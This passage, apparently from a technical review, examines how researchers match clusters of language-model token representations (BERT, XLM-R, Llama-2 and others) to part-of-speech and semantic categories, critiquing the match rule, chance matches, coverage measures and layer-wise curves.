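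Real tagging errors are also more common for some words than others. Taggers rarely mislabel *January*, but they need the rest of the sentence to tell whether *walked* is a past tense or a past participle. Clusters of past-tense verbs therefore probably lose more matches to tagger error than clusters of months do.

Tagging errors can occasionally create matches too. The taggers are built from BERT, so if BERT represents an unusual noun much like a verb, the noun may land in a cluster of verbs and the tagger may label it a verb for the same reason. The cluster would then look more uniform than it is. Taggers built from an unrelated model would provide a better check. The accuracy figures also come from the same collections as the training text, so they may be too high for other text, such as the film reviews Durrani and colleagues ran their sentiment models on.

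### Which total to divide by

For a cluster C and a category Z, the match rule is:

number of words in both C and Z / number of words in C ≥ θ

The formula that Sajjad and colleagues print instead divides by J, which they define as the number of words in the category. They use I for the number of words in the cluster. The two versions can give opposite results.

In a text with 3,000 plural nouns, a cluster of 20 words might contain 19 of them. Dividing 19 by the size of the cluster gives 19/20 = 0.95, so the cluster matches the category at θ = 0.90. Dividing by the size of the category gives 19/3,000 = 0.006, so it doesn't match. A cluster of 5,000 words might contain 2,800 of the plural nouns. Dividing by the size of the cluster gives 2,800/5,000 = 0.56, so it doesn't match. Dividing by the size of the category gives 2,800/3,000 = 0.93, so it matches even though almost half its words aren't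 plural nouns.

The first version measures purity, or how uniform the cluster is. The second measures completeness, or how much of the category the cluster contains. The researchers evidently meant purity. In their appendix, Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster containing only *good* and *great*, which matches "adjective" because more than 90% of its words are adjectives. Dividing by all the adjectives in the text would give a share close to zero. Dalvi and colleagues state the rule in words and refer to 90% of the cluster's tokens. Durrani and colleagues print nearly the same formula but define J as the number of words in the first of the two groups compared. When they compare a cluster with the words from positive reviews, they require 95% of the cluster's words to be in that category, and note that the converse need not hold.

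The results of Sajjad and colleagues also suggest that the denominator is not the size of the category. Each token belongs to only one cluster, so two clusters can't both contain 90% of a category's tokens. If the denominator were the size of the category, at most 48 of the 1,000 clusters in a layer could match the 48 part-of-speech tags, but on average well over 100 match in every model. The mistake thus seems to be in the formula's notation, not in the analysis. Someone who reimplements the method from the formula alone would still get very different results.

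The meaning of "word" is similarly ambiguous. The formula describes clusters and categories as sets of unique words, which suggests word types. But many types belong to several categories. *Walk*, *run* and *talk* all occur as nouns somewhere in a large text, so if the category "noun" contained every type with at least one noun label, a cluster of these words used as verbs would match it. Counting tokens avoids this problem because each token has its own label. Dalvi and colleagues count tokens explicitly, and Durrani and colleagues explain in their discussion of positive and negative words that a "word" means one instance with its own contextual vector.

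Because the rule measures only purity, a match doesn't mean that one cluster contains the whole category. Ten comparative adjectives can form a matching cluster while hundreds of others are scattered across clusters of mixed words. A match also doesn't show why the words are together. For example, Sajjad and colleagues found that more than 98% of the clusters that matched on casing consisted of named entities. These words also shared a type of meaning, which was probably a more important reason for their grouping than the capital letters.

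### Matches by chance

A match is informative only if a random group of words would be unlikely to match. Suppose a category has a share p of all tokens, and someone draws n tokens at random to form a cluster. The probability that at least a share θ of them belong to the category is:

P(match) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from θn (rounded up) to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. With p = 0.30 and two tokens, both must belong to the category, so the probability is 0.30² = 0.09. With 20 tokens and θ = 0.90, at least 18 must belong to it, and the probability is only about 4 in 100 million. It depends heavily on the size of both the cluster and the category:

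| Tokens in cluster | Tokens needed at θ = 0.90 | Category with 10% of tokens | Category with 30% | Category with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0024 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.000000009 | 0.00014 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 18 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00000004 | 0.0002 |

Very small clusters inflate the match with grammar because they can match a category by chance. If 1,000 clusters each contained two random tokens, about 90 would match a category that covers 30% of the tokens, and others would match other categories. Chance matches also affect comparisons between tagsets. Merging narrow tags into broad ones, such as all six verb tags into "verb", lets more clusters match, partly because it removes distinctions the model doesn't make. But the broad category is also larger, so more small clusters match it by chance.

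The low probability of a chance match for clusters of 20 tokens assumes that each token is an independent draw, which isn't true of these data. Sajjad and colleagues kept ten occurrences of each word type, and occurrences of the same word tend to have similar vectors, especially in the lower layers, and usually have the same tag. A cluster of 20 tokens may therefore consist of ten occurrences of *Tuesday* and ten of *Berlin*. If each word always has the same tag, the cluster contains only two independent draws, and the probability of a chance match with the category that holds 30% of the words is 0.09 again, not 4 in 100 million. A cluster containing only occurrences of one unambiguous word would always match some category.

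To limit this problem, Durrani and colleagues consider only clusters with more than five word types. If a cluster has six types, each with the same number of tokens and a fixed tag, all six must belong to the category for the cluster to reach a threshold of 0.95. If the category contains 30% of the types, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.30⁶, or about 7 in 10,000. Even if all 1,000 clusters were this small, we would expect fewer than one such match. But for a category with half the types, we would expect about 16.

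A minimum number of word types doesn't help if one word dominates the cluster. If *Tuesday* accounts for 95 of 100 tokens and five other words appear once each, the cluster has six types, but *Tuesday* alone is enough to reach θ = 0.95. One could fix this by weighting word types equally while still using each token's label.

Chance is unlikely to explain most of the matches in the BERT-era studies. Sajjad and colleagues had 25,000 word types and 1,000 clusters per layer, so the average cluster had at least 25 types. If a category contains 30% of the words, the probability that 25 independent types match it by chance is below one in a billion. Small clusters are more likely to match by chance, and the average cluster size doesn't show how many of them there are.

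A random group of words is also a very easy baseline to beat. Any method that groups similar words, even by spelling alone, would find more uniform groups, because words ending in *-ing* or *-ly* tend to share a part of speech. Researchers could better check for the effect of repetition by adapting the random tags that Hewitt and Liang used to test probes. They could keep the clusters as they are, shuffle the tags among word types, and count the matches again. Every occurrence of *Tuesday* would still have the same tag, so the count would measure how many matches come from repetition and small clusters alone. They could also cluster the words by their letters and apply the same match rule to find out how many matches come from spelling.

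### Scores from part-of-speech induction

Researchers were comparing unnamed clusters with known tags before BERT, in work on part-of-speech induction, the task of learning word classes from unlabeled text. They usually give the whole clustering one score, whereas the match rule gives a yes or no for each cluster.

Many-to-one accuracy gives each cluster the tag that is most common in it, then calculates the share of all tokens for which this tag is correct. If nⱼₖ is the number of tokens in cluster k with tag j, and N is the total number of tokens, then:

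many-to-one accuracy = (1/N) × Σₖ maxⱼ nⱼₖ

The score is called "many-to-one" because several clusters can have the same tag. Like the match rule, it depends on the most common tag in each cluster, but it has no threshold. A cluster that is 89% nouns therefore counts for almost as much as one that is 90% nouns, whereas the match rule at θ = 0.90 accepts only the second. The score also counts tokens, so large clusters have more influence, while an alignment rate gives a cluster of ten tokens the same weight as a cluster of 1,000.

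V-measure also takes completeness into account. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of the tags, H(T), is the uncertainty about the tag of a randomly chosen token, and H(T|C) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the token's cluster. H(C) and H(C|T) are the same quantities with clusters and tags exchanged. Then:

homogeneity h = 1 − H(T|C) / H(T)

completeness c = 1 − H(C|T) / H(C)

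V = 2hc / (h + c)

Homogeneity is 1 if every cluster has only one tag. Completeness is 1 if all tokens with the same tag are in the same cluster. V is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

An example with 20 nouns and 20 verbs shows how the scores differ:

| Clusters | Share that match at θ = 0.90 | Many-to-one accuracy | h | c | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of all nouns, one of all verbs | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
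| Two of 10 nouns, two of 10 verbs | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One of 16 nouns and 4 verbs, one of 4 nouns and 16 verbs | 0% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Forty of one token each | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.19 | 0.32 |

The match rule and many-to-one accuracy both give a perfect score to 40 single-token clusters, which group nothing, while V-measure gives them a low score. The match rule also gives zero to the clusters that are 80% uniform, although they clearly reflect the difference between nouns and verbs.

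V-measure would be hard to interpret with 1,000 clusters, however, because it penalizes splitting a tag across clusters. Separating ice-hockey teams from German cities, for example, lowers the score because both are proper nouns. Suppose there are 48 equally common tags and 1,000 clusters of equal size, each containing only one tag. These clusters are grammatically perfect, but completeness is log₂ 48 / log₂ 1,000 = 0.56, and V is 0.72. In real text, a few tags are much more common than the rest, which lowers H(T) and so the best possible completeness.

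That penalty is reasonable in part-of-speech induction, where the aim is to recover the tagset. But the cluster studies allow a model to make finer distinctions than the tagset does, so a rule based on purity suits them better. Reporting many-to-one accuracy next to the share of matching clusters would still be useful. A layer where most clusters are 85% uniform can have the same low match rate as a layer where most are thoroughly mixed, but its many-to-one accuracy would be higher.

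### Comparing two sets of clusters

The match rule can also be used on groups that aren't linguistic categories. Durrani and colleagues use it to compare a model's clusters before and after fine-tuning, and to compare clusters with parts of speech and with task labels. For the task labels, they define one category as the word tokens from positive sentences and another as those from negative sentences. A cluster has positive polarity if at least 95% of its tokens come from positive sentences.

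To compare two models, researchers run both on the same text, so each token has a vector in both models and the clusters draw on the same tokens. The rule then uses the share of one cluster's tokens that are also in the other. This share depends on which cluster is the denominator. If a cluster of 20 weekday names lies entirely within another model's cluster of 60 date words, the share is 20/20 in one direction and 20/60 in the other. So if fine-tuning merges small clusters into large ones, the old clusters would match the new ones but not the other way round. Results should therefore specify which set of clusters supplies the denominator.

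Matching tokens between two models is harder when the models split text differently. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), which compares concepts in the Qwen and Llama families of decoder models, matches subwords by their character positions in the same sentence. It keeps a subword from one model only if sampled subwords from the other lie completely inside it and together cover all its characters. For example, if one model has *corkscrew* as a single subword and the other splits it into *c*, *orks* and *crew*, the three pieces together correspond to the whole.

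That paper compares concepts across models using a similarity score that is different from the match rule. By this score, concepts in different Qwen models correspond strongly, in a pattern that depends on depth, but the correspondence between Qwen and Llama is limited and local. If the same is true of word clusters, clusters from one model family can't simply stand in for those from another. Across a model's training stages, the score stays above 0.8, which the paper interprets as a sign that most concepts form during pre-training and change only moderately afterwards.

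### Clusters in different languages

Clusters in different languages can be matched by translation instead of by identical words, because words such as *dog* and *Hund* differ and a comparison of identical words would find almost no overlap. A German cluster would match an English one if a large enough share of its words had translations in the English cluster. If nine of ten German animal names have translations there, the share is 0.9.

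In *Exploring Alignment in Shared Cross-lingual Spaces* (2024), Mousi, Durrani and colleagues developed two metrics for clusters in multilingual models. CALIGN measures the alignment of concepts across languages, and COLAP measures their overlap. They studied three models (mT5, mBERT and XLM-R) and three tasks (translation, recognising names and sentiment analysis). In one comparison, they fine-tuned mT5 to translate between French and English, then compared both French and German concepts with English ones.

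Alignment increased in the deeper layers, which the paper attributes to semantic concepts that don't depend on the language. Fine-tuning increased it further. The paper argues that this helps explain zero-shot transfer, where a model learns a task in one language and can then do it in another without further training.

Alignment and overlap can differ, for a reason that becomes clear from a distinction in a survey of the field, Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024), in *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*. Let s be the similarity of two vectors. Two languages are weakly aligned if a word is closer to its translation than to any other word of the other language:

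s(*dog*, *Hund*) > s(*dog*, any other German word)

Strong alignment requires the translation to be closer than any other word of the same language as well:

s(*dog*, *Hund*) > s(*dog*, any other English word)

If the alignment is weak, *dog* may be closer to *cat* than to *Hund*. A clustering algorithm may then put English animal words in one cluster and their German translations in another. With strong alignment, *dog* and *Hund* are more likely to share a cluster.

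Hämmerl and colleagues doubt that strong alignment between languages is always achievable or even desirable. Languages divide up meanings differently, and forcing their spaces into the same shape may remove language-specific information that a model needs. They also argue that comparing whole vectors can miss important similarities. A classifier trained on a task in English can work in German if it uses the task-relevant part of the vector and ignores the part that identifies the language. Clustering by distance uses the whole vector, so it may separate two languages that a classifier could treat alike.

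Matching by translation has a more basic weakness for grammar, because it depends on shared meaning. Suppose an English cluster contains plural nouns for tools and a German one contains plural nouns for food. Both match "plural noun", but no word in one translates a word in the other. Translation would therefore miss a grammatical category the languages share, unless the clusters also happened to cover the same subjects. This may partly explain why semantic concepts are prominent in the cross-lingual results.

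A more direct test gives both languages the same grammatical labels. *Are Structural Concepts Universal in Transformer Language Models?* (2023) represents each word class and grammatical relation by a prototype, a point in the vector space, and identifies a word's category by its distance from the prototypes. It then looks for an orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation or reflection, that aligns one language's categories with another's. Such a transformation leaves all distances within a language unchanged, so it can't create a similar arrangement that wasn't already there. It aligned both word classes and grammatical relations approximately, and significantly better than baselines. Because the method relies on labelled text, it shows that the categories are arranged similarly in different languages but doesn't show that clustering would find them.

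*Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* takes a related approach to meaning and finds that corresponding WordNet concepts have similar representations across languages.

More recently, *Beyond Linear Concepts* used a language model to label concepts shared across languages as semantic, syntactic or mixed. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, syntactic concepts had a local peak within the first four layers. But much of what the languages shared had no label, and the paper cautions that its results don't establish that semantic concepts dominate overall.

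## Measuring coverage

Researchers usually summarize how well clusters match categories with one percentage, which they often call "coverage", but they use the word in more than one way. Sajjad and colleagues use it for the share of clusters that match some category, which is 47.2% for BERT. Hawasly and colleagues use it for the share of categories that some cluster matches. For part-of-speech tags in a fine-tuned BERT, that share is 75.5%. The same clusters can score high on one measure and low on the other, so it helps to call the first the alignment rate and the second category coverage.

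### Two shares and their average

For one set of clusters and one tagset, the definitions are:

alignment rate = number of clusters that match at least one category / number of clusters

category coverage = number of categories that at least one cluster matches / number of categories

Both use the match rule with the same threshold θ. Hawasly and colleagues also combine the two in an overall score, which is simply their mean:

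λ = (alignment rate + category coverage) / 2

Suppose there are ten clusters and four categories: noun, verb, adjective and adverb. Six clusters match "noun", one matches "verb", and three are too mixed to match any category. The alignment rate is therefore 70%. Two of the four categories have a matching cluster, so category coverage is 50%, and λ is 0.60.

A category counts as covered however few of its tokens are in the matching cluster. If the text has 300 verb tokens and the verb cluster contains 8 of them, "verb" is covered, although under 3% of the verbs are in that cluster and the other 292 are scattered among mixed ones. Neither measure is therefore recall, which would be:

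recall of a category = number of its tokens in clusters that match it / number of its tokens

If the six noun clusters contain 540 of the text's 600 noun tokens, recall is 90% for nouns, 2.7% for verbs, and zero for adjectives and adverbs. The average over the four categories is 23%, less than half the category coverage. The BERT-era cluster studies don't report recall, so readers can't tell from a statement that a model "covers" most parts of speech how many of the words are in matching clusters.

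Splitting clusters can also raise both measures without any change to the model. Splitting each of the six noun clusters in two makes 13 of 16 clusters match, which raises the alignment rate to 81% and λ to 0.66. Splitting never lowers category coverage. The share of verbs in a cluster, for example, is a weighted average of the shares in its parts, so at least one part has a share as high as the whole. If every token had its own cluster, λ would be 1.

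### Alignment rates for seven models

Sajjad and colleagues calculated alignment rates for seven 12-layer models and averaged them over the layers. Five of the models were trained on English, and two, mBERT and XLM-R, were trained on many languages. The overall rate counts a cluster as aligned if it matches any category on the full list, from suffixes to WordNet classes.

They then repeated the count with coarser tags. They merged the 48 part-of-speech tags into 27, for example by combining all six verb tags into "verb", and the 73 semantic tags into 15. In this table, each cell gives the alignment rate with the original tags and then with the coarser ones:

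| Model | Any category (%) | Parts of speech (%) | Semantic tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6 → 55.3 | 17 → 39 | 10 → 18 |
| BERT, cased | 47.2 → 61.5 | 13 → 42 | 7 → 15 |
| RoBERTa | 50.1 → 62.9 | 18 → 43 | 10 → 20 |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4 → 63.6 | 16 → 43 | 9 → 18 |
| ALBERT | 51.6 → 64.0 | 17 → 42 | 9 → 17 |
| mBERT (multilingual) | 66.0 → 77.7 | 26 → 53 | 16 → 26 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 72.4 → 81.0 | 24 → 47 | 11 → 21 |

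With the original tags, the overall rate across the seven models ranges from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-R. A higher rate doesn't mean a better model, since XLNet does better than BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, despite its lower rate.

The overall rate also doesn't mean that about half the clusters correspond to grammar, because much of it comes from spelling and word lists:

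| Type of category | Alignment rate across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Shared letter sequences | up to 48% |
| Suffixes | 1–25% |
| Parts of speech | 13–26% |
| WordNet classes | 11–21% |
| LIWC word lists | 5–16% |
| Semantic tags | 7–16% |
| CCG supertags | up to 14% |
| Capital letters | 7–11% |
| Phrase chunks | up to 7% |
| Prefixes, first word, last word | under 1% each |

These rates overlap because a cluster of words ending in *-ly* can match a letter sequence, a suffix and the adverb tag at once. They therefore can't be added up or used to work out how many clusters match only a grammatical category.

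Sajjad and colleagues take the low rates for chunks and CCG tags as a sign that the models don't encode the syntactic hierarchy behind those tagsets. The CCG tagset itself makes this hard to judge, because it splits even a single preposition across several tags. A later experiment by Durrani and colleagues, with film reviews instead of news, also gave much higher rates for the same tagsets:

| Pre-trained model | Parts of speech (%) | Semantic tags (%) | Phrase chunks (%) | CCG supertags (%) |
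|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 17.6 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 20.6 |
| XLM-R | 20.6 | 22.6 | 22.1 | 17.9 |
| ALBERT | 20.4 | 27.3 | 32.6 | 25.6 |

Here chunks have the highest rate for BERT and ALBERT, whereas in the news data they had one of the lowest. The difference may come from how the two studies treated common words. Sajjad and colleagues kept at most ten occurrences of each word, so *the* supplied only ten of their 250,000 tokens. Durrani and colleagues mention no such limit. Function words such as determiners have predictable places in a phrase, so keeping more of them could raise the rate for chunks. The claim that models match syntactic categories poorly therefore depends on the text and perhaps on which words researchers keep.

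### Why the multilingual models lead

The two multilingual models lead the other five by a wide margin in overall alignment. Sajjad and colleagues offer two explanations.

Multilingual models split words into smaller pieces because their vocabularies have to serve many languages, and so include many short letter sequences and fewer whole English words. On the news text, mBERT produced 13% more pieces than the cased BERT. Words that share a piece start with partly identical vectors, and clusters in the lower layers tend to form around that piece. This should mainly increase matches with letter sequences and suffixes, where the largest difference appears, with 25% of XLM-R's clusters matching a suffix, compared with 1% for the cased BERT.

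The other explanation is that a harder training task makes a model learn more about language. A multilingual model has to predict words in many languages, and the uncased BERT has to predict words without capitalization as a clue. Both have more matches with parts of speech and semantic tags than the cased BERT. Sajjad and colleagues present this as speculation and call for more controlled experiments on what affects a model's linguistic learning.

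The data better support finer splitting as an explanation. It has been measured directly, though only for one pair of models, and it predicts the kind of match that increases most. It might also explain part of the lead in parts of speech. If a model splits *walking* into *walk* and *ing*, averaging the pieces moves the word towards other words ending in *-ing*, and a cluster of such words has a good chance of matching the tag for present participles.

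Harder training is a less convincing explanation, because it should produce a general advantage in grammar. But in the film reviews, XLM-R is only 0.2 points ahead of ALBERT on parts of speech and has the lowest rate of the three models on the other tagsets. The uncased and cased BERT models are a closer comparison, but they differ by only three points on the original part-of-speech tags. A proper test would train models with the same vocabulary that differ only in the number of languages.

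### Coarse and fine tags

Merging the tags into coarser categories raises the part-of-speech rate for the cased BERT from 13% to 42%, and the rate at least roughly doubles for every model. Sajjad and colleagues conclude that the models often learn a coarse hierarchy rather than keeping strictly to the finer one.

Dalvi and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT's last layer alone, where 30% of clusters matched an original part-of-speech tag and 50% matched one of nine coarse tags.

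Some increase is inevitable, however. A cluster that is 90% plural nouns is also at least 90% nouns, so merging tags can never lower the alignment rate, and merging them all into one would raise it to 100%. Neither study compared its increase with that from an arbitrary merger into the same number of groups, such as one that puts past-tense verbs with plural nouns. A much larger increase from the linguistically sensible merger would show that the clusters follow the coarse classes. Still, the tripling for BERT seems too large to come from broader categories alone, especially as many clusters contain 20 or more different words.

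The effect on the overall rate is smaller. In the cased BERT, the merger lets about 290 more of the 1,000 clusters per layer match a part of speech, but only about 143 more match anything at all. So at least half of those 290 had already matched some other category, such as a WordNet class. The overall rate for XLM-R rises by 8.6 points to 81.0%, the highest of the seven. The largest gain is 14.3 points, for the cased BERT. (The text of the paper mentions 17 points for the uncased BERT, but its own tables give 13.2.)

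### Three figures for the same model

The part-of-speech alignment rate for the cased BERT is 30% in one study, 13% in another and 17.6% in a third. All three used Ward's criterion and the pre-trained model, without fine-tuning. But they differed in almost everything else:

| | Dalvi and colleagues | Sajjad and colleagues | Durrani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment rate | 30% | 13% | 17.6% |
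| Layers | last layer only | average over layers | overall figure for the model |
| Text | news | news | film reviews |
| Words | rarer words, no closed-class words | words with at least ten occurrences, ten kept | no frequency limit mentioned |
| Clusters per layer (K) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Threshold (θ) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Minimum size | none stated | none stated | more than five word types |

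The 30% figure is the least representative of the whole model because it covers only layer 12. BERT's lower layers contain fewer part-of-speech clusters, so including them lowers the average.

The choice of words probably also contributes to the difference. The rarer words in the first study include many proper nouns, and a cluster of surnames easily matches the tag for singular proper nouns. In the last layer, 23% of the first study's clusters also matched on capital letters, compared with an average of 7–11% across models in the second study. Part of that gap is again due to the layer, so the effect of word choice is hard to isolate.

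The difference between 13% and 17.6% is more surprising, because the third study's settings should have produced fewer matches. It used a higher threshold and a minimum number of word types. It also made fewer clusters, which usually makes them larger and less uniform. The text and the selection of words are the most likely reasons for its higher rate.

Durrani and colleagues also found consistent trends with 1,000 clusters, but this doesn't show that the percentages themselves stay the same. A difference of five or ten percentage points between two papers could easily come from their settings, so it isn't evidence that one model encodes more grammar than another.

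### Category coverage after fine-tuning

Hawasly and colleagues introduced category coverage to compare clustering algorithms on fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned BERT separately on parts of speech, semantic tags and CCG supertags. Fine-tuning makes the upper layers represent the labels more closely, so a good clustering algorithm should recover those labels.

This makes sense as a test of algorithms, but the percentages don't show how pre-trained BERT organises grammar, because the model had already been trained to separate the tags. Durrani and colleagues found that at most 23% of clusters in any layer of pre-trained BERT matched a part of speech, while after part-of-speech fine-tuning the figure reached about 84%. Fine-tuning on a different task can reduce the match. When they trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, its overall part-of-speech rate fell from 17.6%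 to 11.2%.

The comparison of algorithms used 600 clusters and a threshold of 0.95, and counted a match only if the cluster had more than five word types. These are the results for the last layer of the fine-tuned BERT models:

| Tagset | Algorithm | Alignment, equal data (%) | Coverage, equal data (%) | Alignment, full data (%) | Coverage, full data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Agglomerative (Ward) | 47.8 | 60.0 | – | – |
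| | Leaders | 47.8 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 71.1 |
| | K-Means | 60.2 | 60.0 | 68.3 | 75.5 |
| Semantic tags | Agglomerative (Ward) | 46.8 | 50.7 | – | – |
| | Leaders | 46.8 | 50.7 | 58.2 | 61.2 |
| | K-Means | 58.8 | 59.7 | 68.0 | 67.2 |
| CCG supertags | Agglomerative (Ward) | 67.2 | 22.6 | – | – |
| | Leaders | 67.2 | 22.6 | 73.5 | 25.5 |
| | K-Means | 70.5 | 23.6 | 76.8 | 25.9 |

The equal-data columns use between 222,000 and 245,000 tokens, while the full data contain between 797,000 and 923,000. At the smaller size, Leaders does not shrink the data, so it gives the same results as agglomerative clustering.

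On equal data, K-Means has a higher alignment rate for all three tagsets. It also covers more semantic and CCG tags. For parts of speech, more of its clusters match a tag, but they cover the same number of tags.

Part of its lead in alignment may come from the requirement that a cluster contain at least six word types. The reported percentages fit a total of 600 clusters, so clusters below the minimum evidently count as failures rather than being excluded. Agglomerative clustering produces more small clusters, so it would lose more matches this way even if those clusters were perfectly uniform.

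On the full data, K-Means had the highest alignment rate in the last layer for every tagset. For CCG tags, however, Leaders had slightly higher rates than K-Means in layer 10 (79.0% against 75.2%) and layer 11 (78.3% against 75.3%). Hawasly and colleagues suggest that CCG tags are built up hierarchically, which may suit an algorithm that builds a tree.

### How high can coverage go?

The part-of-speech percentages are easier to interpret as numbers of tags. They are all close to multiples of 1/45, so the total was evidently 45 tags, presumably those that occur in the data, rather than the 48 on the full list. Each tag therefore accounts for 2.2 percentage points of coverage. K-Means covers 27 tags on the smaller data and 34 on the full data.

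Coverage of 34 out of 45 may be near the practical limit, because some tags apply to very few words. The tag TO applies only to the word *to*, and another tag applies only to *there* in sentences such as *there is a problem*. A cluster containing only one of these words has too few word types to meet the size rule, and would need a few unrelated words to match the tag. The same is true of the tags for commas, brackets and quotation marks. About a dozen of the 48 tags have this problem, so the size rule, rather than a failure to represent the category, probably explains some of the missing coverage.

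Coverage of CCG tags is only 25.9%, although 76.8% of the clusters match one. Hawasly and colleagues attribute the low figure to the intricate and diverse syntactic functions that the tags describe. The number of clusters also limits coverage, because each cluster can match at most one CCG tag. If the total is the full list of 1,272 tags, the 600 clusters could cover at most 47% of them, and the 461 clusters that match a tag could cover at most 36%. It isn't clear from the percentages how many tags they counted, and a shorter list would raise both limits.

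λ, the mean of the two measures, hides such differences. With 600 clusters and 45 tags, covering one more tag raises λ as much as matching 13 more clusters. λ was 0.41 for two very different results. Agglomerative clustering of layer 10 in the CCG-tuned BERT gave an alignment rate of 63.3% and coverage of 19.1%, while the figures for layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, a decoder not fine-tuned on tags, were 27.5% and 55.6%.

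The two measures can rank models differently too. Hawasly and colleagues fine-tuned three models on parts of speech and applied K-Means to the last layer of each:

| Fine-tuned model | Alignment rate (%) | Category coverage (%) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.3 | 75.5 | 0.72 |
| RoBERTa | 56.8 | 77.8 | 0.67 |
| XLM-R | 56.3 | 64.4 | 0.60 |

BERT has far more matching clusters than RoBERTa but covers one tag fewer. Hawasly and colleagues suggest that BERT stores the same information more redundantly, with more clusters per tag than other models. If so, a high alignment rate partly reflects how many clusters match the same tag.

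XLM-R had the highest alignment rate in the seven-model comparison but comes last here on both measures. This is another reason not to assume that multilingual models generally lead, although it doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, since fine-tuning has changed all three models.

### More data and a model without tuning

When K-Means clustered the full data instead of the smaller sample, coverage and the alignment rate rose for every tagset. Coverage increased by 15.5 points for parts of speech, 7.5 for semantic tags and 2.3 for CCG tags. The number of clusters stayed at 600, so for parts of speech the average cluster grew from about 400 tokens to 1,500. The alignment rate rose even though larger clusters are usually harder to keep uniform.

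A likely reason for the higher coverage is that rare tags have more examples in a larger text. A tag that accounts for one token in 10,000 has about 25 tokens in the smaller sample and 90 in the full data, so it is more likely to form a cluster with six different words in the full data.

Llama-2-7B is the more relevant test of what pre-training teaches a model, because it was not fine-tuned on parts of speech. At layer 20, 165 of its 600 clusters matched a tag, and they covered 25 of the 45 tags. Its alignment rate of 27.5% is far below the fine-tuned BERT's 68.3%, but its coverage is closer, at 55.6% compared with 75.5%. Most of Llama's clusters therefore mix tags, although more than half of the tags have at least one nearly uniform cluster. A version trained for chat gave similar results, with slightly better alignment in the later layers.

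The frequency filter that almost halved Llama's coverage had a much smaller effect on its alignment rate:

| Llama-2-7B, layer 20 | Alignment rate (%) | Category coverage (%) | Matching clusters | Covered tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 27.5 | 55.6 | 165 | 25 |
| Filtered data | 22.2 | 28.9 | 133 | 13 |

One would expect this if the filter removed whole categories of frequent words. Nouns, verbs and adjectives include thousands of different words and supply many of the clusters, so these categories remain after the most common words are removed. But a tag for determiners counts as much towards coverage as the tag for singular nouns. Removing the same number of tokens at random would have shown how much of the drop comes from having less data.

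### What newer studies measure

Llama-2, released in 2023, appears to be the most recent language model with published figures for both alignment and coverage on a standard English tagset. Researchers still cluster the representations of newer models, but they judge the results in other ways.

*Beyond Linear Concepts* uses "coverage" in a third sense, as the share of tokens that belong to a cluster, whether or not the cluster matches a linguistic category. Its density-based algorithm forms clusters where vectors are tightly packed and leaves out isolated ones as noise. The method also lets a token belong to several clusters to different degrees, so calculating an alignment rate would first require deciding how to count partial members.

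Sharma and colleagues come closest to the older method, using the same kind of threshold to match K-Means clusters in code models with syntactic labels. These labels come from the syntax trees of programs, so the results concern the grammar of programming languages, where every symbol has an exact syntactic role.

Other studies have moved from matching categories to explaining predictions. Yu and colleagues assess their concepts by faithfulness, or whether a concept affects the model's output, and by having language models rate them. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* also tests faithfulness, by removing a concept's direction from the vectors. Neither faithfulness nor model ratings require a tagset, so a cluster of words that express disappointment could score well on both while matching no part of speech.

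Some research on grammatical categories has shifted to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) asks whether each part of speech depends on a few sparse features or is spread over many. Token coverage, the share of a category's tokens on which at least one of a chosen group of features is active, suits this question.

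## How concepts are distributed across layers

Researchers cluster each layer separately, so they can count the clusters that match linguistic categories in each layer as well as average the match rate across the model. In BERT and similar models, clusters of words with shared letters or related dictionary meanings are most common near the input, and clusters that match grammatical tags are most common in the middle and upper layers. It is less clear whether current decoder models follow this order, partly because most recent studies locate grammar with probes, which don't measure how representations cluster.

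### Drawing a layer curve

To draw the curve for a tagset, researchers count the clusters that match one of its tags at each layer, then divide every count by the highest one:

height at layer l = matching clusters at layer l / most matching clusters at any layer

Every curve therefore reaches 1 somewhere, whether the tagset matches hundreds of clusters or a few dozen. The curves make it easy to compare where tagsets peak, but they don't show which tagset has more matches. In mBERT, for example, Sajjad and colleagues found that parts of speech match 389 of the 1,000 clusters at their best layer, while the psychological word lists of LIWC match 65 at theirs. A value of 0.2 on the part-of-speech curve thus represents about 78 clusters, more than the LIWC curve represents at its peak.

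The results of Dalvi and colleagues for the cased BERT show how far the height of a curve can differ from the number of clusters:

| Category | Where its curve is high | Matching clusters at layer 12, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter sequences | starting layer | 20 |
| WordNet classes | starting layer and lower layers | 39 |
| LIWC word lists | starting layer and lower layers | 15 |
| Suffixes | lower-middle layers | 5 |
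| Parts of speech | middle and upper layers | 297 |
| Semantic tags | middle and upper layers | 96 |
| CCG supertags | middle and upper layers | 87 |
| Phrase chunks | middle and upper layers | 63 |
| Capital letters | upper layers | 229 |
| First word of a sentence | last layers only | 35 |

Layer 12 has slightly more WordNet clusters (39) than clusters of sentence-opening words (35), even though the WordNet curve is low there and the curve for sentence-opening words is high.

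### The order in BERT and similar models

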